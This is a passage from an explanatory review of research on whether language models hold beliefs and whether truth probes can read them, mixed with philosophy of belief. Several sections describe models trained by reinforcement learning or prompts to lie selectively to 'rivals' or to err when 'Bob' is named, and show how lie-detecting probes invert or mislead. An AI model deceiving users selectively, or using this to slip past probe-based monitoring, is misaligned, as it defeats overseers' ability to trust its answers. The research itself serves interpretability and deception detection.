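| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got 95% of the general questions right and every chakra question wrong. The probe's readings and the model's answers changed together, on the same subjects. A general loss of accuracy in long conversations can't explain this, and neither can a complete change in how the model encodes truth, since the same direction still worked for general facts.

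The general facts were stable partly because of the study's design, since the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions within the test conversations. But when they repeated the analysis layer by layer, the general questions still scored higher than the topical ones in every layer where a probe could reliably read truth, from about a third of the way through the model onwards.

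In the consciousness row, accuracy means agreement with an answer key that counts "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what red looks like). Whether language models have experiences is disputed, so the fall from 86.4% to 36.4% shows that Gemma moved away from the answer key, but not necessarily from truth to falsehood. The chakras conversation is a better test of that, because the answers to its questions are less disputed.

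The word "you" is another problem with the consciousness questions. After a long exchange in which the assistant has described its inner life, "Do you experience qualia?" may be about the character in that exchange. An actor who answers "Yes, I'm the Prince of Denmark" is talking about his character and hasn't changed his mind about whether he himself is a prince. If something like this happens in Gemma, the question is now about a different claim, and the verdict on the original claim might not have changed.

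### Role-play or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model's internal state reorganises to fit whatever role it is playing. Another possible interpretation of these results is that the conversation persuaded the model to believe what it had been saying. Three further experiments bear on which interpretation is right.

In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claims to be conscious and the other denies it. The probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which part the model was playing. These swings suggest role-play, since a person whose beliefs reversed with every speech in a debate would hardly count as having beliefs on the subject. But the model also produces each side's arguments when it plays that part. If the researchers asked their questions right after each speech, the current role would always match the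 most recent argument, and persuasion could produce the same swings if the model were very persuadable. Researchers could distinguish role-play from persuasion by having the user make the arguments while the model keeps the opposite role.

In the second experiment, the user asked for a fictional story, the model's reply told one, and the questions came afterwards. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had. This counts against the idea that the model absorbs whatever claims it has just read. But the model could still be easily persuaded, since even a persuadable reader wouldn't believe a story labelled as fiction.

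Finally, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user said the model had been under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its responses. The model's scripted reply criticised its earlier responses. The readings on chakra questions moved considerably back towards the right answers, but the margin didn't become positive again. Surprisingly, the margin on general facts also shrank, although Gemma still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

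This rapid partial recovery could mean that the model stopped playing a role, or that the criticism changed its belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from pretending it is true or accepting it for some purpose, and someone who pretends normally keeps their original belief. Evidence that the original verdict was still present during the performance would therefore favour role-play, but the experiments never found two verdicts at once, one for the character and one for the model. Without that evidence, "role-play" describes how the readings vary with the conversation, but we can't conclude from it whether the model has a stable belief.

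*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports something closer to ordinary pretence. The models it tested played historical figures, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, who had never heard of DNA. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning all got models to state the figures' views, but truth-probe scores hardly changed. More intensive character training began to change the scores, most clearly in the larger model. The biggest and broadest changes came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

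So playing a part doesn't by itself reverse what a probe reads, which makes the role-play explanation of Gemma's results incomplete. Perhaps the framing matters, because "You are Charles Darwin" makes the pretence explicit, as a request for a story does, while nothing in the consciousness conversation marks the assistant's claims as pretend. The claims also differ, since Gemma's training must have given it overwhelming evidence that DNA exists but much less consistent evidence about what language models experience. Nobody has yet varied the framing and the type of claim separately with the same probe.

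### Model size and steering

Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. The smallest model may not follow a long conversation well enough to be affected by it, so this result doesn't show that its beliefs are the most stable. If so, the problem could get worse for probes as models improve.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. They ran it 100 times from different starting points and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly with no preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of the resulting probes did worse than chance even on general questions. How stable general facts appear therefore depends partly on how well the probe is fitted.

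In a steering experiment, the researchers pushed the model's activations along a direction read just before it answers. With no earlier text, the push made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still favoured "Yes". So a conversation can change how a direction affects the model's answers, and part of the inversion on chakra questions might be a change in how the model encodes answers about that topic. This evidence is indirect, because the direction comes from a different token and isn't the one the main probe used. The researchers also point out that they haven't shown that the model uses the factuality direction at all.

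### When stated views and choices shift too

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied only what models say and do, not what a probe reads. They asked a model for its view, gave it a task that filled its context with text, then asked again. They also measured behaviour by having the model choose between actions that imply a view. For example, someone who says they support veganism should pick the vegan restaurant.

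In some tasks, another model argued with the one under test about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with questionable requests. In others, the model read or researched political material, and the questions covered issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer or the choice changed:

| | Debate: stated / behaviour | Persuasion: stated / behaviour | Reading: stated / behaviour | Research: stated / behaviour |
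|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The debates have the same weakness as Gemma's scripted argument, because each model had to defend one side and might have stayed in that role when questioned afterwards. The persuasion task avoids this problem. One model tried to change the other's view over ten rounds, and the model being persuaded had no side to defend. GPT-5 changed its stated view even more often than in the debates. So models do change what they say in response to argument even when they have no role to play, and the belief-change reading can't be dismissed in general.

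Some of these changes may be reasonable. A person who hears a good argument about a moral dilemma may change their mind, and there is no answer key to check the new answer against. Other changes may mean little, because the models' answers are partly random. Some would have changed even without new text, and small figures such as GPT-5's 1.7% after research could easily be noise. It would be stronger evidence against stable beliefs if nonsense changed these answers as often as arguments did, the way Schouten's random characters changed probe scores.

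Geng and colleagues didn't examine activations, so it isn't known whether a truth probe's readings would have shifted too. Their behavioural results suggest that models often state a new view without fully adopting it as a belief. In GPT-5 and Claude, stated views changed early in a persuasive conversation, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. If GPT-5's persuasion figures for stated views and for choices cover the same questions, the model changed its stated view but not its choice on at least 29% of them.

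## When a probe fails although the truth can still be read out

Probes invert fairly often. The research group EleutherAI tested five linear probes, and each inverted significantly on at least one dataset unlike its training data. But the information was still there for both negated statements and the opposite-day prompt, because a new probe trained on labelled examples from both contexts ranked true above false again. An inversion therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped representing the truth or has learned to hide it.

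### Two labels that always agree

A probe learns from its training examples and their labels. If some other property agrees with truth on every example, labeling the examples by either property gives the same labels and so the same probe. The builder then can't tell from the training data which property the probe measures. Testing it on new examples of the same kind doesn't solve this identification problem, since the two properties agree there too.

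*The Truth Was Never Gone*, a September 2026 preprint by Dylan Jayabahu, uses a game to isolate this kind of failure. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and every prompt sets a new code (say, L for 0 and K for 1), so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

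The probe predicts whether the bit is 1 or 0 from the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The table shows the four possible kinds of trial. The prescribed answer is the one the game's rules require. The last two columns give invented scores for two imaginary probes, one that follows the true bit and one that follows the prescribed answer.

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score of a probe for the bit | Score of a probe for the answer |
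|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Someone who trains a probe only on ally trials sees only the top two rows, where both imaginary probes are perfect. On the rival trials, the AUROC for truth is 1 for the probe for the bit and 0 for the probe for the answer.

A real probe trained on ally trials could fall anywhere between these extremes. But we can score it on rival trials against either label, and the two AUROCs always add up to one. To get its AUROC for the true bit, we take every pair of rival trials in which one has a true bit of 1 and the other a true bit of 0, and count how often the trial with the 1 scores higher. To get its AUROC for the prescribed answer, we need pairs in which one trial has a prescribed answer of 1 and the other a prescribed answer of 0. These are the same pairs with the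 roles swapped, so now we count how often the other trial scores higher. One of the two trials must score higher, or they tie and each count gets half a point. So

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit)

This follows from the labels alone. If a truth probe trained on ally trials scores 0.1 on rival trials, the same probe scores 0.9 there as a detector of the prescribed answer. A researcher who had called it a prescribed-answer probe would report a success.

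### A model rewarded for lying

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for deceiving a rival, and lost points for doing the opposite. After training, it gave rivals the wrong answer every time and allies the right one at least 99.8% of the time.

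At the final layer, a logistic regression probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three separately trained copies of the model. Joint fitting, with correctly labelled trials of both kinds, raised this to 1.000 in all three. Several other models showed the same contrast:

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC on rival trials, trained on allies only | AUROC on rival trials, joint fitting |
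|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded for lying | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded but gave rivals a fixed answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded but gave rivals a fixed answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

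The last two models hadn't learned to lie selectively. Each gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, so its answer was false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes didn't invert, although the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the true bit. This would make sense if an ally-trained probe partly detects the answer the model is about to give. A fixed answer carries no information about the bit, so only the bit itself could have separated the scores on rival trials. Scoring the same probe against both the prescribed answer and the model's actual answer, on trials where they differ, would test this, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

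The inversion also appears only late in the model. In one Gemma copy, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers, but its AUROC on them was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. Presumably the bit dominates the early activations and the upcoming answer dominates the late ones. If so, the arithmetic is the same as for negated statements, with the true bit in place of t_G and the upcoming answer in place of t_P. The probe then inverts once the answer shifts the activations further than the bit does, and joint fitting on equal numbers of ally and rival trials cancels the answer's contribution.

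In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the final-layer probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals more than 90% of the time, then collapsed. The bit stayed readable in the middle layers throughout, with scores of at least 0.86. A researcher who watched only the final layer during training could easily mistake the collapse for a loss of the information.

Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the poor results the paper cites from other researchers. Taufeeque and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.376 outside the training domain after reinforcement learning, and Natarajan and colleagues reported 0.374 for prompted deception. Their probes had different labels and tasks, so the identity above may not apply to them. Still, those averages can't establish that the models no longer represent the truth, since a score below 0.5 means the probe is ranking the examples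 by something related to it.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or stages of training must either fit a new probe in each condition or use the same frozen probe throughout. Jayabahu tested both options on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed and using 15 versions of an instruction to lie to rivals. The versions ranged from hints that revealing the value might be unwise to an order to lie on every rival request.

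Jayabahu fitted the frozen probe to ally trials under one reference instruction. Its AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 across instructions, so it never inverted. Jayabahu also fitted a new probe for each of the other 14 instructions, using that instruction's own ally trials. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the lowest scores might suggest that some instructions reverse the model's representation of the truth.

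In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had correctly classified every held-out ally trial under that instruction. The activations were identical, so the difference can only come from the probes. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the refitted probe's inversion either, because under another instruction the model lied to rivals almost exactly as often (about 80% of the time) and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

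A refitted probe is sometimes more useful than a frozen one. Jayabahu also took a jointly fitted direction from the version of the game that states the bit and applied it, frozen, to a version where the model has to work the bit out. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe tests whether the model still encodes the label in the same way, while a refitted one tests whether there is any linear code for the label in the new condition. If the code changes, only the refitted probe can find the information. But labels from ally trials can't separate the bit from the answer, so a probe refitted on them may be reading either one.

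### What joint fitting can't separate

The jointly fitted probe's score of 1.000 is less conclusive than it looks. It comes from a single-author preprint, and the probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-trained one (700 against roughly 350). Jayabahu didn't compare the two at equal training size, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Sample size probably doesn't explain most of it, because more ally trials would repeat the same ambiguity.

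Joint fitting is also limited in practice because it requires labelled examples of the model lying, which nobody has for a model that has never been caught lying.

The bigger problem is that the system prompt states the bit. The true bit and the digit in the prompt match on every trial, for both allies and rivals, so fitting the probe on both kinds of trial together can't separate them, just as fitting it on ally trials alone can't separate the bit from the answer. The probe may be reading a copy of the digit that the model carried forward from the prompt. Joint fitting rules out an alternative only if the training data contains examples where that alternative and the truth differ.

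The version of the game where the model has to infer the bit addresses part of this. One prompt states that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but the prompt never states this. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie, the jointly fitted probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, it was already readable by layer 4 in a reward-trained Gemma model. The delay suggests that the model computed the inferred bit instead of copying it. However, the instructed model deceived rivals only about half the time and gave allies the right answer only 73% of the time. Reward training failed in three attempts to produce a model that lies reliably about an inferred bit, so the most striking result still depends on prompts that state the bit.

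The queues provide another example of the identification problem. When every training prompt used the "more than" rule, the bit always matched whether the first queue was longer. Probes trained on those prompts learned to detect the longer queue, so their AUROC at layers 16 and 20 was 0 once the rule changed to "fewer than".

### Models trained to err for Bob

An earlier experiment used questions whose answers weren't given in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models answered truthfully when the prompt named Alice instead. The researchers then trained probes on prompts naming Alice and tested them on prompts naming Bob.

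The labels in Alice's contexts were ambiguous because the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could follow either. In Bob's contexts, probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.3 in untruthful ones, recovering 89% of the gap would raise the AUROC in untruthful contexts to about 0.83. The method recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than those used for training.

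So a probe trained on ambiguous data won't necessarily fail in a new context, but we can't tell from its success in the training context which property it has learned. In Bob's contexts, the probes mostly tracked truth. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on correct labels within each context. These recovered the correct answer nearly as well in Bob's contexts as in Alice's, so training the models to err for Bob had removed little of the readable information.

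This is better evidence of retained knowledge than a bit copied from a prompt. But in both contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model would give if the prompt named Alice. A probe might therefore be detecting Alice's answer, which the model could track as one character's answer among others. If a model's default belief is the answer it gives when it has no reason to err, this ambiguity may matter little, since Alice's answers are the best candidates for that belief. It matters more if we want to know whether the model still holds the belief while answering for Bob.

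### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

A probe trained on correctness may also learn to detect the model's own opinion instead of the truth, because a model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. When the model was confident in these judgements, directions trained in the usual way on correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones.

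Lu then estimated a separate direction for each property and tested whether it transferred between mathematical reasoning and factual recall. The endorsement direction transferred better than chance both ways in all four models tested. The estimated transfer of the correctness direction was below chance in every case.

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants a probe to catch mistakes. But a probe that reads beliefs should follow the model's errors too, so it would invert on exactly the cases Lu collected. The endorsement direction is therefore a better candidate for reading belief than one that tracks correctness, although it could also reflect the model's readiness to say "yes, that's right" even when it has little underlying belief.

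### Recoverable information and belief

These experiments show that an inversion doesn't prove a model has stopped encoding which statements are true. Even an AUROC of 0.5 shows only that one probe's direction ranks true statements above false ones no better than chance, and another direction might still separate them. But recovering the truth with a better probe doesn't show that the model believes it.

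In the game with allies and rivals, a model that always gives rivals the wrong bit must have had access to the right one, since otherwise it would be wrong only about half the time. But access doesn't require belief. A receptionist told to give certain callers the opposite of what is written on a card has to read the "1" on it to say "0", but needn't have any opinion about whether the flag is really set to 1. Jayabahu therefore claims that the bit remains recoverable, and makes no claim about belief.

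Sometimes probes can recover information that doesn't show up even in the model's honest answers. In two tests with an inferred bit, Llama-3.1-8B gave allies the right answer about half the time, no better than guessing, yet jointly fitted probes scored 0.87 and 0.96 on the rival trials. The model may have worked out the comparison correctly and then misapplied the letter code, or the information may have played no part in its answers. It is doubtful that even the reward-trained Gemma model uses such information to answer, because pushing its activations along the jointly fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

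## Whether a belief must be the same in every context

A model's activations can contain the truth without the model believing it, so belief must involve something more. The most detailed proposal for what that is comes from the two philosophers who first showed probes failing on negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four conditions for calling a representation belief-like:

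| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What the probe decodes is mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer | Most readings about well-known capital cities are wrong |
| Coherence | Readings respect logic and survive rewording, and the method also works on combinations such as "A and B" | "The cup is to the right of the dog" reads as true, "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
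| Uniformity | The same representation, decoded in the same way, works across subjects | The method works for comparing numbers but not for locating cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in deciding what to write | Altering the representation makes no difference to the output |

All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

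The accuracy and use criteria both rest on the idea that beliefs explain what a system can do. A model that answers geography questions well may do so because it has true beliefs about geography and relies on them. Accuracy matters only on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language would start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it's raining, not about monetary policy.

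To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it's raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should choose something worse, such as the newspaper. Such tests are harder for belief than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help a model whether it is trying to deceive or inform, but what it writes will differ.

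### What uniformity asks for

Failed transfer looks most like a violation of uniformity. In a fully uniform model, a single direction at one layer would mark truth for every sentence, while at the other extreme no direction would work consistently even within a very narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein see as weak evidence against uniformity.

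The condition requires a model to encode truth the same way across subjects. If a model used the same line in activation space for two subjects but reversed which end meant "true", Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two ways of decoding, and so as a failure. The furniture firm's two order books would fail for the same reason.

A model can also satisfy uniformity and still change its verdicts during a conversation, because the condition only compares topics. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss change separately and leave open whether belief requires stability over time. One reason is that philosophers agree much less about how a person's beliefs at different times should fit together than about how their beliefs at one time should.

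They also say they include uniformity for the researcher's benefit. With a uniform representation, a probe could read what a model believes about questions that nobody knows how to answer. They say a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. A lack of uniformity is therefore evidence against one kind of inner representation, and only indirectly against belief.

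How uniform a model looks also depends on the researcher's tools. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when a statement combines several claims. A method that predicted which layer to read for each kind of statement could make the model look uniform again, even though the verdicts appeared at different layers. Similarly, training on both affirmative and negated statements gave a direction that worked for both. But the decoder's flexibility has to be limited, because a decoder with a separate rule for every sentence would work in every context without explaining anything.

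### Properties that coincide with truth

Herrmann and Levinstein want all four conditions because they don't think accuracy or coherence alone can pick out truth. Their reasoning goes back to 2023, when they argued that existing probing methods would probably fail even if language models had beliefs.

Training a probe with labels requires statements that people can label with confidence, which excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists, so a probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. Better data can rule out some alternatives. Adding negated statements, for example, can rule out word association. But no dataset can rule out every alternative. A true claim that nobody believes would separate truth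 from common belief, but nobody would label it true.

Coherence doesn't solve the problem either. Contrast-consistent search looks for outputs that add up to one for a statement and its negation. Now take any property of a statement x, such as being commonly believed, and let C be the claim that x has this property. Then

Pr(x and C) + Pr(not-x or not-C) = 1

because the second claim is the negation of the first. If the probability that x is both true and commonly believed is 0.3, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed must be 0.7. These outputs add up to one just as well as the probabilities of x and not-x do, so the sum can't tell us which of the two a probe has found.

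A probe can even track the truth perfectly without tracking what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, training on labels optimizes a probe for accuracy, regardless of what the model believes.

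Contrast-consistent search also distorts a model's degree of confidence. If a probe outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation, its penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. If it outputs 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, however unsure the model is.

The argument limits what successful transfer can show more than what failed transfer can. A probe that works on every new topic might still be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. The same difficulty arises for any measurement, since finite data always fit more than one property, and scientists usually narrow the options by intervening. This is why we require that the model use what the probe detects. We know the uncle believes his own opinions and not the investor's forecasts because only his opinions guide what he buys.

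### Who assumes that belief is context-free

Researchers who look for truth directions often claim less than their critics suppose. Marks and Tegmark argued that large models linearly represent whether factual statements are true. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that Marks and Tegmark considered a possible explanation for failed transfer, that models represent truth for several types of statement but have no single feature for all of them. Bürger and colleagues' equation has terms for a statement's truth and polarity, but none for what the model believes. Using the equation to detect lies also requires assuming that the model had the right answer when it gave a wrong one. Neither claim requires a belief to be the same in every context.

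Azaria and Mitchell linked belief to whether a probe transfers to new contexts, and *The MASK Benchmark* links it to whether a model's answers are consistent. The stronger claim, that nothing counts as a belief unless it holds across contexts, comes from philosophers writing about people.

Their theories imply different conclusions about the scripted debate in which a probe's readings swung as the model argued for and then against its own consciousness.

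### The case for context-free belief

In 1978, Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from other mental states that carry information. He argued that people can use a belief in reasoning with almost anything else they believe. Someone who believes that the pharmacy shuts at six, for example, can combine this with a belief about how long the bus takes. The rules of grammar stored in a speaker's mind, however, are available only for processing language. Suppose a linguist denies that a certain rule exists, and a speaker believes that the linguist is wrong if it does. The speaker won't conclude that the linguist is wrong, even if the speaker's mind uses the rule every day.

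By this standard, the debating model believes that it is conscious only if the claim combines freely with its other beliefs, so that it might conclude, for example, that being deleted could harm it. If the claim affects only the speeches on one side, it is isolated in much the same way as the grammar rule.

Michael Bratman argued in 1992 that a reasonable person's beliefs don't vary with context, but what they accept can. Someone planning to build a house may take for granted that the costs will be at the top of the estimated range, because running out of money would be a disaster. They accept the high figure for planning but don't believe it, so if a friend offers them a bet that same afternoon on the final cost, they will use their real estimate.

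The debating model looks a lot like this planner. It could accept each side for the length of a speech, in which case the swing would not be evidence about its beliefs. But the planner also has a real estimate, which stays the same throughout, and nobody has shown what the equivalent would be for a language model on the subject of its own consciousness. Bratman's distinction is also partly a decision about how to use the word "belief", since anything that varies with context counts as acceptance. If all of a model's states varied in this way, we could say either that it had no beliefs or that it had beliefs of a looser kind, and no experiment would decide between the two.

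Hannes Leitgeb's theory, set out in *The Stability of Belief* in 2017, concerns new evidence instead of new tasks. In a simple version, a person believes A if

P(A | E) > 1/2 for every E compatible with what they believe

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.85 to the pharmacy shutting at six, 0.10 to seven and 0.05 to five. New information can't lower the probability of six below 0.85 unless it rules six out, so they can stably believe that the pharmacy shuts at six. Now take a fair lottery with 100 tickets. The probability that ticket 7 will lose is 0.99, but it drops to 0.5 if they learn that the winner is either 7 or 8. On this account, someone who treats each ticket winning as a separate possibility doesn't believe that ticket 7 will lose, even though they think this is more likely than the pharmacy shutting at six.

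By this standard, neither random characters nor an instruction to argue one side of a debate should overturn a stable belief, although the arguments themselves might. But even in Leitgeb's theory, belief depends on context in one respect, because what a person believes depends on which possibilities they distinguish. For example, someone who considers only whether ticket 7 wins or loses can stably believe that it will lose.

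### Beliefs as an atlas

People often fail to use what they know. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a friend who was watching television when the power went out. The friend went upstairs to check email, found that the computer wouldn't turn on, and was embarrassed by the mistake, having known all along that the computer needed electricity. A single set of beliefs that is always active can't explain both the trip upstairs and the embarrassment.

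David Lewis described a longer-lasting case in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan imagines that someone with these beliefs would point one way for north on the street and another way on the train, but would never act as if Princeton had an impossible shape. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent on its own, and that different fragments guided him at different times.

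Egan compares this to steering by an atlas instead of a single map. To describe what someone believes, we list pairs, each made up of a belief state and the situations it guides. For Lewis, these would be:

| What the belief state includes | When it guides him |
|---|---|
| The street and the railway both run east–west | On Nassau Street |
| The street and the railway both run north–south | On the train |

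Both states include the belief that the street and railway are parallel, so that belief is always active. The beliefs about compass directions are active only in some contexts.

The situations may have to include tasks as well as places. Egan retells a case from Robert Stalnaker, another defender of fragmentation, about a person who plays chess expertly but sincerely gives terrible advice about it. The person could do both at the same time, so one belief state must guide the moves while another guides the advice.

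Fragmentation can be useful. If some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, keeping them separate can stop errors from spreading to the rest. A person driving around another city doesn't need their knowledge of Baltimore's streets. If fragmentation is common, many human beliefs would fail a test that required them to be active in every context.

Lewis's case gives less support than it seems to for the view that the debating model has one fragment for each side. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, quotes Stalnaker's 1984 account, on which believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim and one's other beliefs were true. Lewis had the same aim on the street and on the train, so only a difference in belief could explain why he would point in different directions. But a debater's aim changes with the side.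 When the model argues for machine consciousness, a good speech serves its aim whether or not the model is conscious, so the speeches give us no reason to attribute two beliefs to it.

The probe's readings are better evidence, since they show a change inside the model as well as in its words. But the readings would change in the same way if the probe partly tracked which answer suited the current side.

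### One believer or several

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that every conversation creates a separate agent. A model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would be two agents, whose aims and beliefs need not agree. The other is that the model's beliefs and aims are stable but it says different things to please different users.

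Neither reply fits the debate very well. The probe's readings swung within a single conversation, so treating each conversation as a separate agent doesn't remove the conflict. And if the model said different things while believing the same thing throughout, a probe that read its beliefs should have given steady readings.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the question of whether models have real beliefs by discussing quasi-beliefs instead. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, even if real belief requires more. He accepts that models are too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them, but thinks they are consistent enough on others to have many. On this view, a model could quasi-believe that the Earth is round and have no quasi-belief about its own consciousness. He also attributes quasi-beliefs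 to an entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which raises the same difficulty when a debate occurs within one conversation.

We could divide the model further and treat each side of the debate as a separate character. This is close to the view of Murray Shanahan, who is wary of attributing beliefs to the model at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he warned that words such as "believes" make language models seem more human than they are. He argued that a bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, so it may contain knowledge as an encyclopaedia does, but it makes no judgements. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict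 text.

In 2023, Shanahan and two co-authors proposed thinking of chatbots as playing characters. In a game of twenty questions, a person chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may never have chosen one. If we return to the same point in the game several times and ask it to reveal the object, it may name a different one each time, always consistent with its earlier answers.

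On this view, one character in the debate believes it is conscious and the other doesn't, and neither has changed its mind. Lampinen and colleagues cite this view when they attribute the swings to role-play rather than to a deeper change in the model's knowledge or "beliefs". But their contrast suggests that the model has underlying knowledge or beliefs that stay the same, whereas Shanahan's view doesn't require any underlying beliefs. The role-play view also has to explain why readings on general facts stayed fairly steady after long conversations that reversed the readings on the topics discussed. The characters may share most of their general knowledge, but then this shared knowledge is a good candidate for what the model itself believes.

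Eric Schwitzgebel's account, developed in 2001 and 2002, doesn't require a yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes something. He argues that believing something means matching a profile of dispositions closely enough. The profile covers what a person would say and do, what they would conclude, what would surprise them and how things would feel to them. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old friend's surname might recognise it in a list but be unable to produce it. They are in between believing and not believing that this is the friend's name, and the best we can do is describe which dispositions they still have.

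Schwitzgebel also allows that some behaviour which doesn't fit a person's beliefs can be excused. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage needn't believe that the theatre is burning, and an instruction to argue one side seems to be a similar excuse. What the model would say and do outside the debate therefore matters more. Steady answers there would count towards a belief, while answers that varied with small changes in wording would make it an in-between case. The model's internal representations matter only through their effect on what it is disposed to say and do, so a change in the truth direction would not by itself be evidence against belief. Language models may still fall short of the full profile of a believer if they have no feelings.

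### Four descriptions of the same swing

These theories suggest four ways to describe what happens when the model switches sides:

| Description | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Revised belief | The model's verdict, in response to evidence | How it weighs evidence |
| Fragments | Which of two belief states guides it | Both belief states |
| Pretence | What it treats as true for the part | Its own verdict |
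| A different claim | What the question is about | Its verdict on each claim |

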